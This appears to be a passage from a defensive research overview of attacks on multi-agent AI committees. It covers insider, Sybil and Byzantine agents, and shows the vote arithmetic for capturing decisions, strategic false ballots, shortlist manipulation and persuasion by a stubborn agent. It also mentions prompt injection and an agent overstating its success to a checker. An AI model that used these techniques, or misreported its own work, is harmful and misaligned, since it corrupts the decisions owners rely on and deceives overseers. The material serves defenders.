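# Manipulating groups of AI agents through votes, trust, false information and recommendations

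## How groups of AI agents decide, and what manipulating them means

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes in information, decides what to do and acts on the decision, often with tools such as a web browser or a payment system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. Two or more agents make up a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows, through means such as a message or a file that both can edit. A collective is a set of agents whose messages, votes or ratings together produce one decision.

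Developers build groups of AI agents in the hope that several agents will catch mistakes that one would miss. However, a group can be attacked in ways that a single agent cannot. The group needs a procedure for reaching agreement, and its members need a way to judge which agents to rely on. An attacker who corrupts either can change the group's decision while most members still work as their owners intended.

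Such groups are still uncommon outside laboratories. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found in mid-2026 that companies ran many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent assigns subtasks to worker agents. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Most of the evidence on manipulated groups therefore comes from experiments with a few agents.

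### Ways of reaching one decision

The simplest method is a vote. In *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for running conversations among agents, an agent can name one option, approve several, rank them all, or spread up to 25 points among them. The framework also offers consensus protocols, in which agents talk until over 50%, over 66% or all of them agree on one answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a version in which the agents confer for a fixed number of rounds, then pass their reasoning to a moderator agent, which opens the next round.

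Researchers who study attacks define consensus more strictly, as a state in which all honest agents hold the same decision, right or wrong. An honest agent is one that pursues the group's stated goal, though it can still be mistaken.

Whether agents should talk before they decide seems to depend on how capable they are. In the legal-reasoning tests of *L-MAD* (2026), consensus protocols generally beat voting when the models had 30 billion parameters or more, and voting clearly beat consensus at around 8 billion. The proposed explanation is that smaller models tend to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning uncritically, while voting keeps each analysis separate until the end. These results concern ordinary errors. A deliberate persuader could do more damage to groups of larger models than the results suggest, because persuasion works through discussion.

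Many systems combine these methods. In a common debate format, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers, reconsiders over a few rounds, and then votes. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces notation for discussion groups of this kind. In round *t*, agent *i* sees the task and the earlier messages and decisions of its neighbours, *N*ᵢ, then produces a new message and a current decision. After at most *T* rounds, a resolution mechanism, such as a majority count, turns the final decisions into an outcome. A defender can ask who controls what reaches an agent, how the agent responds, and how the resolution mechanism works.

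When a lead agent decides with input from advisers, no votes need to be counted. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses a representative agent that reads its peers' answers and forms a single conclusion from them. The advisers affect the decision only through how the representative interprets their answers, so an attacker needs to convince only that one agent.

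Agents in an open market may never meet. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, lists marketplaces of buyer and seller agents as a standard pattern. A buyer's agent may choose a partner by its reputation score, a number summarising past conduct. Thousands of separate ratings act as a slow collective decision about who gets business. Reid and colleagues point out that this works only if agents keep the same identity; otherwise, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

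### Steering, blocking and degrading

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) defines group manipulation attacks as attempts to undermine the integrity of collective decisions by "disrupting consensus mechanisms and trust dynamics within an agent group". It classes these attacks as social engineering, along with impersonation. The methods it lists include spreading false information, tampering with a recommendation algorithm, and building trust over repeated interactions before exploiting it.

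A definition of group manipulation is more useful to defenders if it includes the attacker's purpose. Defined this way, manipulating a group means steering, blocking or degrading its decision by corrupting how it reaches agreement or whom it trusts.

Steering a group means moving it to an outcome the attacker has picked, and blocking means preventing agreement or delaying it until it is no longer useful. Ju and colleagues tested both by putting one malicious agent in a group with three honest ones, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Their blocking test was a game in which agents start at random positions between 0 and 20 and try to agree on one number within ten rounds. The attacker cut the share of games that ended in consensus from 46% to 14%. Their steering test was a three-round debate over multiple-choice questions, in which the attacker argued for a wrong option fixed in advance.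 The group's accuracy fell from 69% to 25%.

The honest agents failed to gather in more than half of the games even without an attacker, so a deadlock alone is weak evidence of an attack. The accuracy figure counts every wrong majority as a failure, so it does not by itself show how often the majority chose the attacker's answer rather than another wrong one. On the other hand, Ju and colleagues counted only the honest agents' final answers, so the damage came entirely from persuasion. An attacker on a real committee would usually have a vote as well.

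Delay is a milder form of blocking. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a trained attacker in an earlier version of the number game with GPT-4o agents. The attacker lowered the consensus rate from 95% to 83% and lengthened the average game from 4.3 rounds to 4.9. A delay of about half a round matters little in a game, but it might decide the outcome of a purchase with a deadline.

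An attacker may want only to degrade a group's decision, without favouring any particular option. The attack succeeds if the group chooses badly, or if it chooses well but spends too much time and money doing so. Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which false feedback led agents to misallocate resources, and others that made agents repeat tasks until they tied up a target's bandwidth. This aim is probably the hardest to spot, since the group still delivers an answer and nobody obviously profits.

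Groups can also go wrong without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe one such failure, false consensus, in which agents agree on a shared mistake and then reinforce it. They cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Seven agents running on one model can therefore agree unanimously on an error.

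### Outsiders, insiders and multiplied identities

An outsider is not a member of the group and manipulates it through what its members read, such as a web page, a product document, a customer review or the output of a tool. The outsider may never learn how the group votes.

An insider takes part as an ordinary member while serving a hidden goal. It uses the same interface as everyone else and, as Sun and colleagues specify, cannot alter its peers' prompts, memories or outputs. It has to influence them through argument, using framing, ambiguity, and agreement on some points to win on others. In Ju and colleagues' study, the insider also knew the number of agents, who could see whose messages, the rules of the discussion and the instructions its peers had received. That is a lot to know, though a company's own compromised agent might well know it. Computer scientists often plan for a worse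 case, the Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different peers.

The remaining type of attacker uses Sybil identities, which are seemingly independent identities that one party controls. In *Security of Internet of Agents*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) outline a scenario in which an adversary registers thousands of agents with forged descriptions and floods a vote. A seller can manipulate ratings the same way, by inventing customers to vouch for it. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Running many agents is not wrong in itself, but it becomes a problem when a voting rule or reputation system counts them as separate opinions.

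Attackers can move between these roles. Wang and colleagues describe intent deception, where an agent claims a legitimate purpose to gain access and then acts harmfully. An outsider can also take over a member. An agent can have a hidden goal even when no attacker is involved. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that overstates its success to a checking agent because a rollback would hurt its performance score. The checking agent receives the same false report whether the cause is sabotage or a badly chosen metric.

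### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection is the better-known attack on agents. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in the material that the model may obey. Xu and colleagues consider this blurred boundary between data and instructions the essence of the attack. In one of their examples, hidden text on a web page led an agent to change a stock order from Microsoft to Nvidia.

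A group of agents can be manipulated even if no agent mistakes information for instructions. For example, a forged review might claim that a software supplier passed a security audit. An agent that treats the review as information, weighs it and reports it to its peers has followed its instructions, but the group may still buy the wrong product. A filter that searches text for hidden commands would miss the review because it contains none.

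Prompt injection and manipulation of the group can each make the other easier. An agent that follows injected instructions keeps its membership, vote and reputation, so one successful injection gives the attacker an insider. The instructions may also tell the agent to pass them on to other agents, a pattern known as prompt infection, which can give the attacker several insiders. Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to assume that requests from upstream agents have been approved. A group may therefore obey an attacker's commands more readily if the attacker has first earned its trust. Reid and colleagues also cite a risk assessment that counted 506 injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours but gave no success rate.

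Security guides tend to split group manipulation across several categories. OWASP lists agent communication poisoning (false information in the channels between agents), rogue agents, and human attacks that exploit delegation and trust between agents. It has separate entries for memory poisoning, identity spoofing and goal manipulation (which covers prompt injection). None of its seventeen categories is about the collective decision itself. One remedy it recommends against communication poisoning is to have several agents confirm critical decisions by consensus, but this helps only if the attacker has not already manipulated those agents.

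### A committee of seven

Suppose a company needs new payroll software and gives the choice to seven agents. A recommender, the mechanism that selects or ranks what agents see, picks four suppliers from a registry of sixty: Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Alder holds the current contract. A rating service gives each supplier a reputation score from 0 to 100, based on reports from earlier customers' agents.

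Two committee members supply most of the facts. The research agent reads the suppliers' documents and the public web, and the reference agent fetches the reputation scores. The cost, legal, security and integration agents each judge those facts for their own area, and a chair agent runs the meeting. In each of two rounds, every agent tells all the others which supplier it prefers and why. Then each agent casts one vote, and a supplier needs at least four votes to win.

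The agents' votes count equally, but some agents have more influence over what the others think. The security agent's past warnings mostly proved right, so its peers give it a larger trust weight, which is the share of influence an agent grants to a particular peer when updating its view. The research agent's influence is less obvious. Five of its peers have never opened a supplier's document and know only what the research agent reports.

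An influence map sets down these dependencies, together with the places where an attacker could get in.

| Who or what influences whom | What passes along the link | Possible entry point |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and recommender → all seven agents | Four names, in ranked order | Registry entries; the ranking rule |
| Supplier documents and the web → research agent → the other six | Prices, features, audit claims | A planted page; the research agent itself |
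| Earlier customers' agents → rating service → reference agent → the other six | One score per supplier | Ratings from Sybil identities |
| Each agent → the other six, in both rounds | Preferences and reasons | An insider in any seat |
| Past results → trust weights | Extra influence for the security agent | A good record built up for later misuse |
| Seven votes → chair agent | One vote each | False voters; a tampered count |
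| Chair agent → purchasing system | The order and access rights | The chair agent's instructions and tools |

If a supplier wins, the chair agent signs a one-year contract and gives the new software access to the company's personnel records. The company cannot take back data it has already shared. If nobody reaches four votes, Alder's contract renews automatically, so an attack that only keeps the committee divided is enough for Alder, but Birch has to steer the committee into choosing it.

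The decision also has effects after the meeting. After three months, the committee rates the supplier it chose. The rating becomes part of the supplier's reputation score, which the recommender uses to draw up shortlists for other buyers.

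## Counting how many votes an attacker needs

Suppose the committee must first answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Birch meets the company's security requirements. Each of the seven agents is right 75% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the majority decides. The probability that exactly *k* agents are right is C(7, *k*) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from seven. The majority is right when four, five, six or seven agents are right. These cases have probabilities of 17.3%, 31.1%, 31.1% and 13.3%, so the majority is right 92.9% of the time (adding the probabilities before rounding).

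The group is more reliable than any of its members, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to panels of AI systems. If each adviser is independently right more often than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows.

If one seat goes to an insider that always votes for the wrong answer, the right answer still needs four votes, but only six agents can supply them. Each additional insider leaves one fewer agent to vote for the right answer.

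| Insiders | Right votes needed | Majority is right: independent honest agents | Majority is right: identical honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 92.9% | 75% |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 83.1% | 75% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 63.3% | 75% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 31.6% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 of 3 (impossible) | 0% | 0% |

With three insiders, the committee is right only if all four honest agents are right, which happens 0.75⁴ = 31.6% of the time. An attacker therefore needs four votes to be certain of winning, but wins more than a third of the time with two. With two insiders, the committee is already less reliable than one honest agent working alone.

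The last column describes honest agents that all give the same answer every time. Such a group is no more accurate than one honest agent, but up to three insiders can't make it less accurate, because the honest agents vote as a block. However, anything that misleads one honest agent misleads them all, so an attacker with a convincing false document may not need any insiders.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

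Real committees lie between these columns, and groups that run on one model lie close to the last column. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on fact checking, mathematics, code review and common misconceptions. They used a statistical model that assumes a hidden score behind each vote, and estimated the correlation between the scores for each pair of votes. For repeated samples from the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was barely better than a single sample. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used language models to stand in for human voters, has a similar result. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%.

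Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% if the judges had erred independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%. Kohli converts the overlap in errors into a number of effective votes:

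effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Seven agents with the same correlation would be worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.39), or about 2.1, and adding more agents could not raise the figure above 1/φ, or 2.6. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. These figures measure how much information the votes carry, not how many votes an attacker must win, since a committee of seven agents still counts seven votes.

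Li and Hai derive a related limit. If agents are right with probability *p* and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote among infinitely many agents is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The open-weight models they tested had an average correlation of about 0.6 with models from other families. At that correlation, infinitely many agents that are each right 75% of the time would still have an error rate of about 19%, which is higher than that of the seven independent agents in the table.

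The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different developers solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the comparison of over 350 models mentioned earlier, found more correlation between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between individually accurate models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9, because the best judges failed on the same hard items.

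Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may achieve little. Suppose two agents wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The probability that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is now the correlation between the errors themselves. If each agent accepts 25% of false audit claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared mistakes only from 13.0% to 11.1%. Gorbett and colleagues measured that drop in correlation when they paired models across families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The rate of shared false acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. A more accurate agent from the same family can be a better addition than a less accurate one from elsewhere.

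Choosing models by how differently they have behaved seems to work better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for measured diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The gains were modest. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, wrong majority answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per hundred questions.

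*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if all members of a group are wrong on the same fraction β of questions, no vote among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. In a test of 67 models, all of them missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, although this figure rests on only 17 such problems. Majority votes often score well below the 1 − β limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

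Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When seven independent agents with 75% accuracy all agree, they are wrong about once in 2,200 cases, but Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula, seven independent agents at 75% should split with at least two votes on each side about 55% of the time. A much lower rate suggests shared errors, although easy questions also make splits rarer.

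### Adding voters and raising the threshold

An attacker that cannot capture existing members may be able to add new ones. Suppose six honest agents vote 4 to 2 for Cedar over Birch. If Birch's seller adds three fake (Sybil) identities, Birch wins 5 to 4, although no honest agent changed its vote. To overturn a lead of *m* votes, an attacker must add *m* + 1 votes, or *m* if it wins ties. Capturing members takes fewer votes because each captured vote moves from one side to the other. In this example, capturing two of Cedar's four supporters would be enough. Which method is easier depends partly on how difficult or expensive it is to create a fake identity.

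A fixed list of voters stops this attack as long as nobody can tamper with the list, but a fixed threshold does not. The committee's rule that a winner needs four votes makes sense for seven voters, but in the count of nine above, both Cedar and Birch reach four.

Raising the threshold makes it harder for attackers to steer a vote to the outcome they want, but easier for them to block a decision. Suppose five honest agents, each right 75% of the time, and two insiders vote on whether to approve a supplier. If the supplier is bad and the insiders want it, it passes a four-vote threshold 36.7% of the time, because only two honest agents need to make a mistake. A six-vote threshold cuts this to 1.6%, but it also lets the two insiders block every good supplier, since the honest agents have only five votes.

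The right threshold depends on how much harm a committee does by accepting a bad proposal compared with rejecting a good one. Li and Hai calculate a loss by adding the rate at which the committee rejects good proposals to a weighted rate at which it accepts bad ones. The weight grows with the harm from accepting a bad proposal and with how common bad proposals are, and the larger the weight, the stricter the threshold should be. On held-out test items, choosing the threshold based on this loss reduced the average loss from 60.3 under simple majority to 52.5 (both multiplied by 100). Allowing for correlated errors reduced it further, to 50.8. Li and Hai did not include attackers, so a defender should repeat the calculation with one or two hostile votes before choosing a threshold.

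They also describe a case in which unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of a proposal's quality than approval with some dissent. This can happen when agents' judgments are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

### When members tell different peers different things

The arithmetic so far holds only if every agent sees the same votes. If each agent counts the votes from messages it receives, a Byzantine member can send different votes to different agents. Suppose three honest agents vote for Birch and three for Cedar. The seventh agent tells Birch's supporters that it chose Birch and Cedar's supporters that it chose Cedar. Each side counts a 4 to 3 victory for its own choice, so the honest agents disagree about what the committee decided.

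Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how many traitors a group can tolerate. In their scenario, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

Three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent different orders, so it must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was ordered to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently.

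Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger groups by having each of the three generals simulate up to *f* others. A method that let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors would also solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. A group therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* members that behave arbitrarily, and seven agents can tolerate two.

They also give a method that achieves this bound. Each lieutenant passes on what it heard from the commander, then what it heard from the other lieutenants, for as many rounds as there are traitors to tolerate, and takes majorities of the reports. With seven agents and two traitors, one agent needs 156 messages to communicate its vote reliably, and all seven need 1,092. Adapting such protocols to language models is a separate problem. A committee can avoid these messages by having a chair collect all the ballots and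 publish one count, but it must then trust the chair.

Digital signatures prevent a traitor from misreporting what a loyal member said. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and identify the commander as a traitor. According to Lamport's note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), a group using signatures needs 2*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors, so seven agents could tolerate three.

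These results guarantee that the honest agents agree, but not that their answer is correct. In the opening example, the committee has a 63.3% chance of being right with two traitors and a 31.6% chance with three, even if every honest agent sees the same count. If the research agent reports a false audit claim, a perfect protocol ensures only that all its peers receive the same false claim. Lamport and colleagues note that a few traitors can swing a majority only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and suggest that neither choice could then be called bad. But a purchasing committee's honest agents may be evenly divided because they have misunderstood a contract, in which case one choice could still be bad.

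The bound also depends on knowing who is a member and how many members could fail together. The method without signatures assumes that a recipient knows who sent each message, but this can be meaningless if several senders are Sybil identities owned by one party. If all seven agents run on one model, a single malicious document might compromise more than two of them at once.

### False ballots

The committee must eventually choose among several suppliers, and this creates an opportunity that a yes-or-no vote does not. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for misstating its preferences. Their theorem applies to rules that meet these conditions:

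- The ballots determine a single winner, without any element of chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- No voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

Under any such rule, there is at least one set of voter preferences for which some voter can get a result it prefers by casting a false ballot.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only three voters. Applied to the suppliers, one agent ranks Alder first, another ranks Birch first, and the third ranks Cedar first, Birch second and Alder last. The supplier with the most first places wins, and Alder wins ties. If all three vote honestly, each supplier gets one vote and Alder wins. The third agent can't make Cedar win with any ballot, but if it votes for Birch, Birch wins 2 to 1, which it prefers to Alder winning.

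The seven-agent committee has the same weakness. If three agents vote for Alder, three for Birch and one for Cedar, no option reaches four votes and Alder's contract renews. If Cedar's supporter prefers Birch to Alder, it gains by pretending that Birch is its favourite. An observer who reads the ballots as expert opinions would then overestimate support for Birch.

The theorem does not show how often such chances arise or whether language models would notice them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to find out. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, and covers five voting rules. In half of the elections, a false ballot can help the model. The prompt gives the model its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program tries every possible ballot to find those that would improve the result.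 The model receives one of four instructions: vote sincerely, seek the best outcome, remember the value of honesty, or act as a voting expert.

The benchmark's publication contains only reference figures, including how often a randomly chosen valid ballot would improve the outcome in elections where improvement is possible. It has no results from language models.

| Voting rule | How an option wins | Random ballots that help | Average gain from the best ballot |
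|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 26.9% | 1.32 places |
| Borda | Most points, with more points for higher ranks | 12.8% | 1.32 places |
| Approval | Most approvals, with no limit per voter | 18.7% | 1.10 places |
| Instant runoff | Repeated elimination of the option with fewest first places | 29.9% | 1.32 places |
| Copeland | Most wins in head-to-head comparisons | 21.7% | 1.25 places |

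The gain is how far the winner moves up the voter's ranking. The designers gave each rule the same number of elections open to manipulation, so the table does not rank the rules by safety. Random ballots help the voter least often under Borda and most often under instant runoff. But an earlier study of more than 100,000 small neural networks, cited by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, found that when voters had limited information, Borda was relatively easy to learn to manipulate and instant runoff relatively hard.

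Evidence from a related setting suggests that language models can exploit such chances. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that pair participants with partners based on the preferences they submit. Agents with full information often did better by misreporting their preferences under one procedure, the Boston mechanism. Under another, EADA, misreporting often backfired even when a false report could have succeeded.

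An attacker can use an ordinary program to find a useful false ballot instead of relying on the model's skill. Four suppliers allow only 24 complete rankings, so the program can test them all once it has the other ballots. The committee makes this easy because its agents announce their preferences twice before they vote. An insider can use those announcements to work out which false ballot would help, even without persuading anyone.

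A vote between two options avoids the problem, because no voter gains by supporting the one it likes less. But it gives a lot of power to whoever selects the two options. Drawing one ballot at random also avoids the problem, though few companies would choose software that way.

### Choosing the options, their order and the tie-break

Someone who controls the shortlist can change the winner without casting a vote. Suppose Birch would beat Alder 4 to 3, but the recommender adds Cedar, a product similar to Birch that takes two of its votes. Alder then has three votes to two each for Birch and Cedar, and would win under plurality. Under the committee's rule, no supplier gets the four votes it needs, so Alder's contract renews. Honest voters can choose only from the shortlist they receive, and the recommender can draw up 487,635 different shortlists of four from the sixty registered suppliers.

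The order of decisions can matter just as much. Suppose three agents rank the suppliers in the order Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, two rank them Cedar, Dogwood, Birch, and two rank them Dogwood, Birch, Cedar. Majorities then prefer Birch to Cedar, Cedar to Dogwood, and Dogwood to Birch. If the chair holds a vote between two suppliers and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore make any supplier win by leaving it out of the first vote, even though every agent votes honestly.

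The order of names on a single ballot may also affect the vote. When Kohli's nine judges chose between pairs of answers, all of them showed some preference for the first answer, despite instructions designed to prevent this. A bias that all agents share pushes every vote the same way, so it doesn't cancel out in a larger group as one agent's bias could. Showing each agent the names in a different random order would at least stop one list from favouring the same supplier in all seven votes.

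Ties and missing votes need rules too. In the three-voter example above, a tie-break in Birch's favour would have made the false ballot unnecessary. The committee has no explicit tie-break, but the automatic renewal works like one that always favours Alder. Missing votes can also help Alder, because the right answer still needs four votes. If two honest agents fail to respond, those four votes must come from the remaining five agents, as if the missing two had voted against the right answer.

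### What to check before using a voting rule

Before adopting a rule, the committee's owner can test it on past decisions and on invented ones:

1. Fix the list of eligible voters before suppliers enter the process, and record who controls each agent. State whether the threshold is a share of that list or of the ballots received.
2. Change one, two and then three votes in past decisions and count how often the winner changes. Repeat this with the aim of preventing a decision.
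3. Give the agents questions with known answers and measure how often they fail together. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 questions, and Kohli advises caution if it is less than half the number of agents. Where no answers are available, put opposite claims to each agent separately, as Gorbett and colleagues suggest. Two agents that both accept "Birch is cheaper than Cedar" and "Birch is dearer than Cedar" share an error, though this test misses agents that are consistently wrong.
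4. List every ballot an agent could cast and look for false ones that pay. For seven voters and four suppliers, a short program can do this for thousands of invented elections.
5. Keep ballots sealed until the last one arrives, then let every agent confirm that the published count includes its own vote correctly.
6. Write down what happens after a tie, a late ballot, an unreadable ballot or a failed vote, and who benefits. If the rule uses a random draw, make the draw after voting closes.
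7. Rerun the decision with the names in a different order, with one losing supplier removed, and with one rejected supplier restored. If the winner changes, a person should examine how the shortlist came about before the chair signs a contract.

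## Estimating how far a persistent agent can move a discussion

Most groups talk before they vote, so an attacker with one vote can gain others by changing its peers' minds. Counting votes alone therefore works only if every honest agent's choice is fixed. The number of votes the attacker gains depends on how firmly its peers hold their views, how much weight they give the attacker, and who hears whom.

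*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) estimates a persistent agent's influence with a formula that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. The attacker in this analysis defends the same answer in every round. It cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions or decide who talks to whom, and its language model is no more capable than theirs.

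### How an agent revises its view

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent's view is a set of probabilities, one for each option. Write *s*ᵢ for the view that agent *i* forms before it hears from anyone, and *b*ᵢ(*t*) for its view after *t* rounds. Its view after the next round is

*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = γ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γ)α*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)

The first term pulls the agent back towards its initial view, and γ is its stubbornness. The second term is the part of its current view that the agent keeps, which depends on its retention, α. The third term is an average of its peers' current views, weighted by the agent's trust in each peer *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ. An agent's trust weights add up to 1, so it can give one peer more weight only by giving the others less.

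Suppose every honest committee member has a stubbornness of 0.2 and a retention of 0.3. Each member's new view is 20% its initial view, 24% its current view and 56% its peers' average view. If the cost agent initially gives Birch a 20% chance of being the best supplier and its peers' average stays at 50%, the cost agent moves to 37% after one round and 41% after two, and eventually settles at 42%.

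To find where an agent settles, set its new view equal to its current one and solve. The result is a mixture of its initial view and its peers' views, and the peers' share is the agent's susceptibility:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

For the committee, ψ is 0.56 / 0.76, or about 0.74. Raising either γ or α lowers ψ, except that when γ is zero, ψ equals 1 for any α below 1. In that case, an agent that changes its mind slowly ends up just as far from its initial view as one that changes quickly.

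### Why one agent can capture an agreeable group

When no agent is stubborn, the agents converge on a shared view. If they all have equal influence, that view is the average of their initial views.

If one agent, the attacker, never changes its view, the others move part of the way towards that view in each round, and nothing pulls them back. They can all stop moving only when they share the attacker's view. Abedini and colleagues show that this happens even if the others have little trust in the attacker and it has no special competence, as long as its messages reach them directly or through intermediaries.

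Capture can take many rounds. In a group of seven with equal trust weights and a retention of 0.3, the average distance between the honest agents and the attacker shrinks by about 12% per round. On average, the honest agents have moved 22% of the way to the attacker's position after two rounds and 71% after ten. If one honest agent also refused to move, and its peers trusted it as much as they trusted the attacker, the remaining five would settle halfway between the two, which would help only if the immovable honest agent were right.

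### Where the attacker sits

Any stubbornness above zero prevents complete capture. The final average view is then a weighted mixture of all the agents' initial views, and the attacker's influence is its weight in that mixture. Abedini and colleagues calculate this weight for two kinds of network. In a fully connected group, like the committee, every agent hears every other. In a star, the agents called leaves communicate only with a central agent, the hub. A moderator or lead agent that passes messages between advisers is a hub.

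The table applies their formulas to seven agents, including one attacker, with ψ at 0.74 and equal trust weights. The last two columns give the attacker's share of the honest agents' average view, leaving out the attacker's own view.

| Attacker's position | Share of the final average view | Share of honest agents' views, eventually | Share of honest agents' views after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
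| Hub of a star | 77% | 74% | 69% |
| Member of a fully connected group | 42% | 32% | 16% |
| Leaf of a star | 29% | 18% | 6% |

The leaves hear only the hub, so it does not have to compete for their trust. Their only protection in the formula is their attachment to their initial views. In a group of seven, the hub's share of the final average stays below half only if ψ is below about 0.42, which requires a stubbornness of about 0.5 at the same retention.

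In a fully connected group, the attacker's trust weight matters a great deal. With equal weights, each honest agent gives each of its six peers 0.167. The attacker's share passes half when its weight rises above

((*N* − 2) / *N*) × ((1 − ψ) / ψ)

where *N* is the number of agents. For the committee this is about 0.255. The security agent already has extra trust because of its record, so an attacker that took over that seat might start above the threshold. A leaf would need about 0.55 of the hub's trust to do the same.

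These figures depend heavily on how stubborn the other agents are, which an owner can only estimate. In the fully connected committee, the attacker's share of the final average is 58% if their stubbornness is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and 27% if it is 0.4. Higher stubbornness reduces the attacker's influence, but it may also keep the agents from ever agreeing. An honest agent that is mistaken and unusually stubborn gains influence in the same way as an attacker.

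### From influence to votes

An attacker with a 42% share of the average view can win every vote or only its own, depending on the honest agents' initial views, so the 42% is not its chance of winning. Suppose the attacker wants the group to choose Birch over Cedar, and all six honest agents initially give Birch a 30% chance of being the better product. In a long discussion, they settle at 52% and all switch to Birch. If they start at 20%, the same influence moves them only to 45%, and they all still vote for Cedar.

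The number of rounds also matters. Agents that start at 30% reach 41% after the committee's two rounds and don't pass 50% until the seventh. If the attacker were the hub, the agents would reach 69% after one round. Limiting the number of rounds can therefore protect a fully connected group whose agents begin with a clear preference, but it does little against an attacker at the hub.

### How well the formula describes real agents

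Abedini and colleagues tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on discussions among agents running on six language models. The agents answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, a test of choosing the right software tool for a request. Each question had five options. The agents answered alone, then discussed for ten rounds, reporting a probability for every option each time. They never saw the formula, and the researchers fitted its parameters to the reported probabilities afterwards.

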